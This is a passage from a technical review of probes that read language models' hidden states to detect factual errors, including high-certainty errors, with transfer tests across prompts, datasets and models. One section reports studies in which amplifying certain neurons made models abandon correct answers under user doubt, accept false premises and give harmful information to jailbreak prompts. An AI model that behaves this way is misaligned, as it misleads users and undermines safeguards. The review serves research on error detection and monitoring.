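| Inconsistent only | Not reported | 0.86–0.96 |
| A natural mixture | Not reported | Not reported |

The most informative missing result is the AUROC on self-consistent errors for a probe trained on a natural mixture. Selecting the training errors would have gained nothing if this were also 0.75 to 0.86, but would be essential if it were close to 0.5. Simhi and colleagues found only a small gap between their two probes, which suggests the first possibility. However, their CM errors come from questions the model can answer correctly, and self-consistent errors may behave differently.

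A direct test needs two training sets and two test sets. Each training set could contain 300 errors and the same 300 correct answers. The ordinary set would include 60 high-certainty errors, roughly the natural share, and the specialised set would include 195 (65 percent). Using different errors instead of repeating the same ones would show the effect of the mix without adding to the risk of memorisation. One test set would contain only high-certainty errors and the other only uncertain errors, with the same correct answers in both. Enough of these correct answers should be high-certainty that the probes can't succeed by detecting uncertainty.

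All answers to one question should again stay on the same side of the split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies probes for corrupted reasoning, does this by holding out whole problems.

The two probes also need the same false alarm rate. The simplest way to arrange this is to set each probe's threshold so that it flags 10 percent of a separate group of correct answers. The share of high-certainty errors each probe catches is then a CM-Score that a lower threshold cannot inflate.

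The test set has to be fairly large. Suppose the two probes disagree on a tenth of the certain errors. A researcher would then need about 300 certain errors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. A difference of three points would take about 860, and a difference of one point nearly 8,000. Pooling several preambles and both datasets should yield a few hundred certain errors, so a test for a five-point gain is feasible with existing methods, but a one-point gain would be very hard to confirm.

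If the specialised probe catches more high-certainty errors at the same rate of false alarms, it uses a signal that the ordinary probe does not. The second test set would show how much worse it does on uncertain errors. If the two probes perform equally well on high-certainty errors, the improvement in CM-Score probably came from a lower threshold, and lowering the ordinary probe's threshold could give the same benefit.

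## Finding out what the probe is reading

A probe that detects errors the model makes with high certainty must be using something in the hidden states that correlates with error, but it need not be a sign of falsehood. It could be how strongly the model recalls anything about the subject, how readily the model answers without knowledge, or just the length of the answer. The difference shows on new questions, where a probe that responds to weak recall will miss falsehoods the model recalls strongly and flag true answers about obscure people.

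### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. In an example adapted from the paper, a model's training data often mention Barack Obama and Chicago together. That association leads the model to answer correctly when asked where Obama taught law, but wrongly when asked where he was born. The paper calls the wrong answer an *associated hallucination*. If the model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace, the answer hardly depends on her name, and the paper calls it an *unassociated hallucination*.

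They built their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using fixed templates for a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They took greedy answers from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the errors, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that the name could no longer influence the answer. They then measured how far the output probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

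JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / M(x)]

P is the set of probabilities before blocking, and Q is the set after. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and log 2, about 0.69, if P and Q have no outcomes in common. Suppose there are only two possible cities. If blocking "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, M is 0.5 for each city and the divergence is 0.37. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is only 0.005.

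An error counts as associated if its divergence is higher than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states of the person's name changed the output strongly for both, and much less for unassociated hallucinations. This check does not rely on the attention blocking that defined the groups. Cheang and colleagues also used the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when answers lie closer to their own group than to the other. In Llama it was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations against correct answers, but 0.002 for associated hallucinations against correct answers.

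The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two groups of hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, and their centres are 2 apart along a single direction. The average distance between two hidden states is about 90.51 within a group and 90.53 across groups, so the silhouette coefficient is close to 0.0002. A linear probe along the right direction would still have an AUROC of 0.92, so only a trained probe can show whether such a direction exists.

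### How well probes detect each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors of that kind and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, along with three scores that don't use hidden states.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
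|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token, final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 87 percent of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 32 percent of correct answers.

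The popularity score is the average monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. It detects unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe, which suggests that a probe trained on ordinary errors could get most of its accuracy from how familiar the subject is. For people in the least popular of the three bins, 94 percent of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1 percent were associated ones. In the most popular bin, the figures were 34 and 14 percent, and 52 percent of answers were correct. Associated hallucinations thus made up about 1 percent of errors in the least popular bin and 29 percent in the most popular. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations, which are the hardest errors to detect, will be more common in use than in the dataset as a whole.

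An AUROC of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is still better than guessing. It may understate the signal, because this probe read only the final layer, while Tan and colleagues searched all layers for the best one. It may also overstate the evidence for a truth signal, because the threshold ensures that every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. If half of the correct answers fall below that average and the rest resemble the associated hallucinations, a detector that measured only this dependence and treated strong dependence as a sign of error would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The attention probe scored only 0.58, so dependence may not be that easy to measure from the model's internal states. Comparing associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the same threshold would settle whether the probe detects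 more than dependence on the name.

Including associated errors among the 1,000 training errors also lowered the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8. A specialised probe would have the same problem if most of the high-certainty errors it was trained on were associated.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to decline questions it would get wrong and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it got right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28 percent of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly, so it did not separate these two groups. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. Refusal is a harsher test than probing because the model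 has to change its behaviour and not just its internal numbers, but the two tests gave consistent results.

### Correct answers that the model does not give

Two other experiments suggest that models often encode the correct answer to a question they get wrong. One is the steering test by Simhi and colleagues, who changed the model's activations as it answered:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for correct answers − average for errors)

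They applied this to the 48 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) whose activations best distinguished errors from correct answers. With α = 5, the success rates on TriviaQA were 13 to 21 percent for known-answer errors and 5 to 7 percent for errors on questions that had failed the knowledge check. On Natural Questions, the rates were 7 to 23 percent and 2 to 7 percent, respectively. At least 93 percent of correct answers stayed correct on both datasets.

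Steering is more useful as an experiment than as a way to fix errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, with realistic preambles, it corrected 16 percent of known-answer errors and made 3 percent of correct answers wrong. With 18 correct answers for each error, steering would make about 55 correct answers wrong for every 16 errors it corrected.

The gap between the two groups does not show that the steering direction represents truth, because a direction that only strengthened recall would produce the same pattern. It would help a model that had learned the right answer but failed to retrieve it, and do little for a model that had never learned it. Associated hallucinations would distinguish the two explanations, because stronger recall should make "Chicago" more probable as Obama's birthplace, while steering towards truth should make it less probable. Simhi and colleagues also computed a different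 vector for each group of errors, and using one vector for both would make the comparison cleaner.

The experiments by Gekhman and colleagues are harder to explain by recall of the subject. They define a model's knowledge of a fact through pairs of answers to the same question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

The question about who makes the Volvo B58 had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, for a K of 0.375. The probability of "True" did so in five pairs, and the linear probe in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues use the term *hidden knowledge* for cases where a score that uses the model's internals has a higher average K than every score that uses only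 its outputs.

All the answers in a pair concern the same subject, so a probe that measured only the subject's popularity or the question's difficulty would score them equally and gain nothing. The strength of the association also cannot explain the Volvo case, because the probe ranked "BMW" second from last even though it was by far the model's most probable answer.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They used that answer as the correct example and sampled at high temperature until they got a wrong answer to the same question. The two classes therefore contain the same questions, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared errors about some people with correct answers about others. The correct examples are always the model's first choice, so the probe might have learned to detect that instead of correctness. But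 a probe that had learned only this would rank answers by their probability, and the actual probe did better than that ranking.

Hidden knowledge has limits. For 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list by hand. The probe then ranked it first in 9 percent of all questions, or only about one in six of these cases. The dataset's wording may have helped the probe a little, since a full official name could look different from the model's own attempts. Adding wrong names in the same style would test this. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, while choosing the most common answer gave 22.0 percent.

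### Whether the findings conflict

These results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. A probe can rank answers well and still misjudge a single answer, as the scores for the Volvo question show. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 chance of being correct, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. It ranked the answers perfectly, but a detector that flagged everything below 0.5 would reject all six, including the correct ones. Similarly, a hidden state for "Chicago" could resemble those of correct answers about other people, even though the probe would give "Honolulu" a higher score if it scored both.

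The groups of errors also differ, as the table shows.

| Study | How the errors were chosen | Must the model know the answer? | Must it be certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | The wrong answer depends strongly on the subject | No | No |
| Simhi and colleagues, steering test | A preamble turns a correct answer into a wrong one | Yes | No |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Any wrong answer among the candidates | No | No |
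| Tan and colleagues | 15 further samples have the same wrong meaning | No | Yes |

Associated hallucinations tend to have low entropy, so many are probably high-certainty errors, but the two groups are not the same. Agreement among samples detected associated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.62. If they had all been self-consistent, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5, so a fair number must vary from sample to sample.

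An error made with high certainty can also be unassociated, meaning that it depends little on the subject of the question. A model might give "John" with high probability as the father's name for anyone it knows nothing about, and blocking the person's name would barely change the answer. If a set of high-certainty errors contained many such defaults, a probe could do well on it by recognising missing knowledge, and still fail to detect errors like "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

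Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, better than the 0.63 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations. Default answers, the choice of layer and the use of a neural network could each explain part of the gap, but the questions may matter even more. With only four templates, all about people, a probe can learn little about which topics produce more errors. TriviaQA and SciQ cover many topics, so a probe can learn that errors are more common in some of them.

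Probes for ordinary errors seem to depend heavily on missing or weak recall. They probably also use some information about whether a particular answer is right, because the same-question results are hard to explain otherwise. It is unclear how much of that information remains in high-certainty errors. Steering succeeded on known-answer errors at every degree of certainty, but Sadeghi and Becker's attempt to steer models towards "unknown" had little effect on errors that the models repeated. Researchers can find out whether high-certainty errors are associated or unassociated by blocking attention to the subject, which takes one extra pass through the model per question. They can then report the AUROC separately for each kind.

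### Neurons linked to over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suggest instead that H-Neurons, the few neurons their sparse probe uses to predict errors, reflect *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. A model would show this tendency if it invented an answer rather than responding "I don't know."

To test this, they multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, and 1 leaves them unchanged. They then measured four kind of behaviour:

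- Accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats.
- Following false information in the prompt, such as an invented claim about Marie Curie.
- Abandoning a correct answer after the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- Giving harmful information in response to a jailbreak prompt.

All four generally became more common as the factor increased, with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, tripling the activations would add only about five or six points. The trend was also uneven. As the factor rose, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubtful users more often at first and then less often, and some other models' rates dipped on false premises and jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model into states it never reaches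 in normal use.

If the account is right, the probe may miss some of the errors that a model makes with high certainty. A model that makes up an answer to comply with a request may show signs of over-compliance, but a model that has learned a falsehood answers the question as it does when it is right. The training set does not separate these cases, because it includes any question that the model got wrong ten times out of ten. Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons when measuring detection, but they describe no such comparison for the four behaviours, so some of the change in behaviour could come from disturbing any small group of neurons.

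Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The detection result replicated, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of this performance may come from distinguishing refusals from attempted answers.

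Their interventions are less convincing. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-Neurons switched off | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance tests (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) compare the H-Neurons with the unchanged model, not with the random neurons. In Gemma, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as switching off H-Neurons did. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by twice as much as switching off H-Neurons lowered it. If H-Neurons cause errors, switching them off should raise accuracy rather than lower it. The over-compliance account could fit this result,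 since a model that is less ready to answer would also give fewer correct answers, but Cavus and colleagues did not rerun the four behavioural tests.

They also found that the selected neurons are largely interchangeable. Of the 22 H-Neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. When they refitted the classifier on resampled training data, the average Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was 0.45 to 0.69. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

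The penalty on the weights explains this. Suppose two neurons have nearly identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is the same for weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), so small chance variations in the data determine which neuron it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a penalty on the squared weights, which favours spreading weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the highest-ranked ones. A sparse probe can therefore be a good detector without locating the source of the errors. Similar doubts apply to a probe on hidden states that has only 70 high-certainty errors to learn from. Refitting it on resampled questions and comparing the directions of the weight vectors shows how much the result depends on particular examples.

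### Matching errors with correct answers

The most useful check, and one of the easiest, is to match each certain error with a correct answer of the same length about an equally popular subject, then measure the probe's AUROC on the matched pairs. Matching on length controls for the difference in first tokens that Simhi and colleagues found. Page views are a reasonable measure of popularity when the question names a person, place or work.

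Suppose 80 percent of the errors and 20 percent of the correct answers concern obscure subjects, and the probe detects only whether a subject is obscure. A random error outranks a random correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with it with probability 0.32, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Matching the errors with correct answers about equally obscure subjects lowers it to 0.50. This rarely requires discarding any errors, because correct answers are much more common than high-certainty errors.

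One can also train a classifier on length, popularity and the available certainty scores, then add the probe's score as an input and measure how much the AUROC rises. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues for this kind of baseline, which combines several signals from the output, because good performance from hidden states alone does not show that they add anything to those signals.

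Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Scoring a right and a wrong answer to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes any difference that depends only on the question. For example, if the model answers "Sydney" with high certainty when asked for Australia's capital, researchers can run it on both "Sydney" and "Canberra" and check which answer the probe scores as more likely to be wrong.

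### Shuffling the labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit random labels, so a builder should test how well the whole procedure performs when there is nothing to learn. The builder can do this by shuffling the "correct" and "wrong" labels and repeating every step, including the choice of layer, a few hundred times with a new shuffle each time. The shuffled probes should average an AUROC of 0.5 on the test set, and the real probe should beat nearly all of them.

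With 60 errors and 60 correct answers in the test set, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.05. If a builder chose the best of 32 layers on the test set itself, and the layers were independent, probes trained on shuffled labels would average about 0.61. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. Still, any average clearly above 0.5 means the test set has influenced the probe.

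Shuffling should give all answers to the same question the same random label, even if the question occurs under several preambles. A probe that scores well on these labels can only have memorised the questions, which means that some questions are in both the training and test sets. This test will not reveal a probe that relies on popularity or length, because shuffling also removes any link between those features and the labels.

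### Moving the hidden state along the probe's direction

A builder can test what the probe's direction does by adding a small multiple of it to the model's hidden states, starting before the model begins its answer. Starting at the last token of the answer, where a probe usually reads, would be too late because the model has already produced the wrong answer by then.

In a trial by Simhi and colleagues, steering the residual stream with α = 5 left the model unable to answer any question correctly, including those it had previously got right. It is therefore safer to start with small changes and to compare each one with a change of the same size in a random direction. The test also has to include questions the model answered correctly before steering, because the effect on those answers helps to identify the signal the probe is reading.

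| Effect of moving towards "correct" | What the direction probably reflects |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers become correct, and correct ones stay correct | Something close to truth, or better access to stored answers |
| The model's first choice becomes more probable, right or wrong | Strength of recall, or certainty |
| The model refuses more or less often on all questions | Readiness to answer |
| The same changes as with a random direction | Something that does not affect the answer |

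A probe can still detect errors after the last outcome, because a hidden state can contain a reliable sign of error that plays no part in producing the answer. But the builder then has no evidence about why the sign is correlated with error, and so has less reason to expect the probe to work on a different kind of question.

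## Testing the probe on other prompts, datasets and models

A probe that works on held-out questions from its own dataset can still fail when users phrase their requests differently, ask about other subjects or switch to a newer model. In published tests, probes work well on new prompts, lose some accuracy on new datasets and usually fail completely on the hidden states of an unrelated model. A builder who changes models can still reuse the labelled answers, or use one fixed model to process the answers of all the others.

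### New prompts

Simhi and colleagues tested probes for known-answer errors on four styles of prompt: instructions to be truthful, requests in the voice of a persona such as a nervous grandmother, the story about Alice and Bob, and ordinary requests for help. They trained a linear classifier on answers from one style and tested it on answers from another. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, this lowered accuracy by less than 5 points compared with training and testing on the same style. Other models and Natural Questions gave similar results.

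The errors differ considerably between styles, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.29 to 0.47. If two styles cause equally many errors, 45 to 64 percent of the errors under one recur under the other. The probes therefore had to detect many errors on new questions, but the recurring questions may have helped them. Simhi and colleagues put 70 percent of the answers in the training set. If they split each style separately, 31 to 45 percent of the test errors would be on questions whose answers were labelled as errors in training. Holding out the same questions under every style would remove this advantage.

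These errors were not selected for certainty. A probe trained on high-certainty errors has far fewer examples to learn from, so it could lose more than 5 points.

### New datasets

Tan and colleagues trained probes on the self-consistent errors in one dataset and tested them on the self-consistent errors in the other. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test errors came from the same dataset. The table shows how much each probe's AUROC fell and how far it still exceeded that of P(True), which needs no training.

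| Model and test dataset | AUROC on self-consistent errors | Change from training on the test dataset | Same change for inconsistent errors | Lead over P(True) on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.75 | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
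| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.74 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Transferred probes lose an average of 0.06 on self-consistent errors and 0.02 on inconsistent ones. On SciQ, they still beat P(True) comfortably. On TriviaQA, they lead by at most 0.08, and P(True) does better for Mistral-12B, so someone with no labelled answers from the new dataset may gain little from a probe. The change of dataset is also fairly mild, since both datasets consist of short factual questions in English.

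Probes trained on TruthfulQA do much worse on other datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 when such probes were tested on SciQ, CSQA (commonsense questions) and FEVER (claims to verify). Probes trained on each of these datasets scored 0.61 to 0.96 on that same dataset, so each did contain a usable signal, though it lay in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

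How well a probe works on a new dataset depends on the direction that separates errors from correct answers there. Suppose that in each of two datasets, errors differ from correct answers along a single direction, that this direction separates them with an AUROC of 0.85, and that the spread is the same in every direction. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, a probe trained on the first dataset has an AUROC of 0.70 on the second. At 90 degrees it has 0.50, and at 110 degrees 0.36.

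TruthfulQA may be a bad source of training data because its questions target popular misconceptions. A probe could learn from it that familiar-sounding answers are wrong, whereas in most trivia sets they are usually right. A specialised probe could learn the same thing if most of the certain errors it is trained on are misconceptions. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC on SciQ and CSQA by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen2-7B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

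The sparse classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained on TriviaQA also lost 3 to 7 points of accuracy on Natural Questions and BioASQ for the three smaller models, and 8 to 16 points for the three larger ones. *CrossHallu* (2026), which uses data in English and Arabic, found that probes generally transfer better between domains than between languages.

The least encouraging results come from more realistic data. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments on the same two models and got nearly the same results. The study then replaced the false statements with more plausible ones, to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true statements. The accuracy of the best Llama 2 probe fell from 83 to 74 percent on the same five topics.

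Next they used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, kept the questions that the model got right about half the time, and tested each probe on questions from a trivia website that they had left out of its training set. Average accuracy was only 55 to 59 percent, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold did not help.

These are not certain errors, because a model that is right half the time is plainly unsure. But Servedio and colleagues also made the test harder, in a way that matters for certain errors, by including both right and wrong answers to every question. A probe therefore gains nothing by recognising difficult questions or obscure subjects. If the scores are normally distributed, 59 percent accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. Tan and colleagues' probes could use difficulty, since each question in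 their data has only one greedy answer. Part of their higher AUROC probably comes from difficulty, and that part seems the most likely to change with the dataset.

### Reusing the probe's weights on another model

A probe's weights only make sense in the coordinates of the model it was trained on. Rotating every hidden state in a model, and adjusting the matrices that read and write those states to match, would not change the text the model produces. Nothing in training favours one rotation over another, so two models trained separately will almost certainly store similar information along different directions.

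Suppose one model's hidden states are centred on (0, 0) for correct answers and (2, 0) for errors, while another's are centred on (0, 0) and (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92 on the first model if the standard deviation is 1. On the second model it gives both groups the same average score, so its AUROC is 0.50. With real hidden states, the probe's weights are even less likely to match another model's error direction by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

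In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state width. The moved probes performed no better than guessing. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same across five pairs of models, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

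Transfer works much better between versions of one model, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps its coordinates. Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers from six instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the base versions. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on three datasets, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning had also changed the H-Neurons less than the average neuron. But activations often change in size during fine-tuning, so Gao and colleagues did not trust the old threshold and reported only AUROC. Anyone who reuses a probe this way needs some answers from the new version to set a new threshold.

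For unrelated models, the most direct solution is to learn a map from one set of coordinates to the other:

hidden state in model A's coordinates ≈ M × (hidden state in model B) + c

Finding the matrix M and the vector c requires running both models on the same texts, but no labels. In the two-dimensional example, M would swap the coordinates. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, learned such maps between the final hidden states of independently trained models, and a classifier built for one model mostly made the same decisions on mapped states from another. Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one worked much better than the reverse, which helps someone who wants to reuse a classifier after switching to a better model. However, the classifiers in the paper did not detect factual errors.

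*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) describes an attempt closer to error detection, using probes for whether an answer is faithful to the text in the prompt. Rotating the probe weights of Vicuna-7B to match those of Mistral 7B improved transfer, but not to the level found between related models. The improvement is evidence that the two models share some structure, but the method does not reduce the labelling needed, because it finds the rotation using trained probes from both models.

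Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a map. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its hidden states and those of the anchors:

coordinate i = arccos [ g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) ]

Here g(x) is the list of hidden states from all layers for prompt x, joined end to end, and aᵢ is the i-th anchor. With 300 anchors, each prompt gets 300 coordinates, whatever the model's size. Rotating g(x) and the anchors together does not change these coordinates. For example, the angle between (3, 4) and the anchor (1, 0) is 53 degrees. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), which are still 53 degrees apart.

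In the main trivia test, probes on these coordinates transferred almost without loss on SciQ and MMLU, a set of exam questions, with AUROCs above 0.94. But these probes predict which of the offered options is correct, not whether the model's answer is wrong. For example, if the options for Australia's capital are Sydney and Canberra, the probe should output "Canberra" whichever the model picks. If the model is usually right, a probe can do well at this by predicting the model's choice. Predictions of that choice transferred with AUROCs of 0.98 or more. When the model is certain but wrong, such a probe would be wrong too.

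The results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. With two options per question, the AUROC fell from 0.89 for probes tested on the model they were trained on to 0.73 for probes transferred to another model. Most of the drop came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on this dataset. Every probe transferred to it performed close to chance, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well.

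A test on maths problems comes closer to error detection. The probes predicted, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the model would get the right answer. The AUROC was 0.82 when a probe was tested on the model it was trained on, and 0.78 when it was transferred to another model. Problem difficulty could explain much of this, since a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for others. Probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did barely better than chance (0.52), although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79.

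CHORD also uses relations between hidden states, but its detector is much larger. It cuts the hidden states from selected layers and tokens into blocks and computes how similar each pair of blocks is and how far apart the two blocks are in the model and the text. A neural network then classifies the whole pattern. During training, Deng and colleagues repeatedly held out one of the training models and favoured changes to the detector that also helped on that model. They trained the detector on two families of models and tested it on a third. Its AUROC, averaged over seven datasets, was 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for semantic entropy and about 0.52 for a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design.

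This is the strongest published evidence that a detector can work on a model it was not trained on, but the test covered errors of all kinds, not only those made with high certainty. Deng and colleagues also count an explicit refusal as truthful, which makes some answers easy to classify. In their preliminary tests, both models answered the same questions, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising questions that the first model had got wrong. Recognising questions would help less with high-certainty errors if different models make those errors on different questions.

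### Reusing labelled answers

Whether an answer is correct does not depend on which model gives it, so a builder who switches to a new model can run it on the old questions and answers, record its hidden states and train a new probe without grading the answers again. But the builder cannot tell from the old labels which of the wrong answers the new model would give itself, or how certain it would be of them.

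Simhi and colleagues compared the known-answer errors of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on questions that both models in a pair could answer. The Jaccard similarity was only 0.09 to 0.16. (They write that they divided the number of shared errors by the number of questions that both models know. With error rates of 4 to 14 percent, that could hardly give 0.16, so they presumably divided by the number of questions that either model got wrong.) If two models make equally many errors, these similarities mean that 17 to 28 percent of each model's errors are shared. The overlap is still greater than chance, since two models that each got a random 5 to 10 percent of the questions wrong would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.03 to 0.05.

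The overlap may be even smaller for self-consistent errors, since Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6 percent of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. If a builder reused 300 of the Qwen errors to train a probe on the Llama model, the Llama model would make only about 29 of them itself with the same consistency. It would give many of the other wrong answers a low probability, and a probe could do well in training just by detecting this. The probe couldn't rely on low probability when the Llama model answered "Sydney" with high certainty.

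Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on a dataset not tailored to the model was worse at detecting that model's errors, though they give no figures. Azaria and Mitchell's probe also did worse when it was applied to sentences that OPT had written instead of prepared statements.

The questions and the checked reference answers are worth keeping because they take the most human work. The builder should have the new model answer the questions, then select the errors it makes with high certainty. At least the test set has to consist of the new model's own errors.

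### Letting another model read the answer

Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe combines a probe on the original model with one on a verifier model. The next table gives its AUROC on self-consistent errors, with the gain over the original model's probe alone in brackets. The verifier is Qwen2.5-14B, or Llama-3.1-70B where Qwen2.5-14B gave the answers.

| Model and test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
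|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.87 (+0.07) | 0.83 (+0.10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.85 (+0.05) | 0.80 (+0.06) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.84 (+0.01) | 0.82 (+0.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.91 (+0.05) | 0.87 (+0.10) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.81 (+0.06) | 0.79 (+0.05) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.93 (+0.08) | 0.88 (+0.09) |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.85 (+0.08) | 0.85 (+0.07) |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.85 (+0.03) | 0.79 (+0.09) |

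The verifier helps in all 16 cases, and on average it helps more when the dataset changes (0.08) than when it stays the same (0.06). With a verifier, a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another does slightly better on average than a single probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

In every case, the verifier is larger than the model that gave the answer, so it probably encodes more facts. Tan and colleagues tried four other verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, where the model's own probe scored 0.825. The weight λ is the verifier's share of the combined score.

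| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

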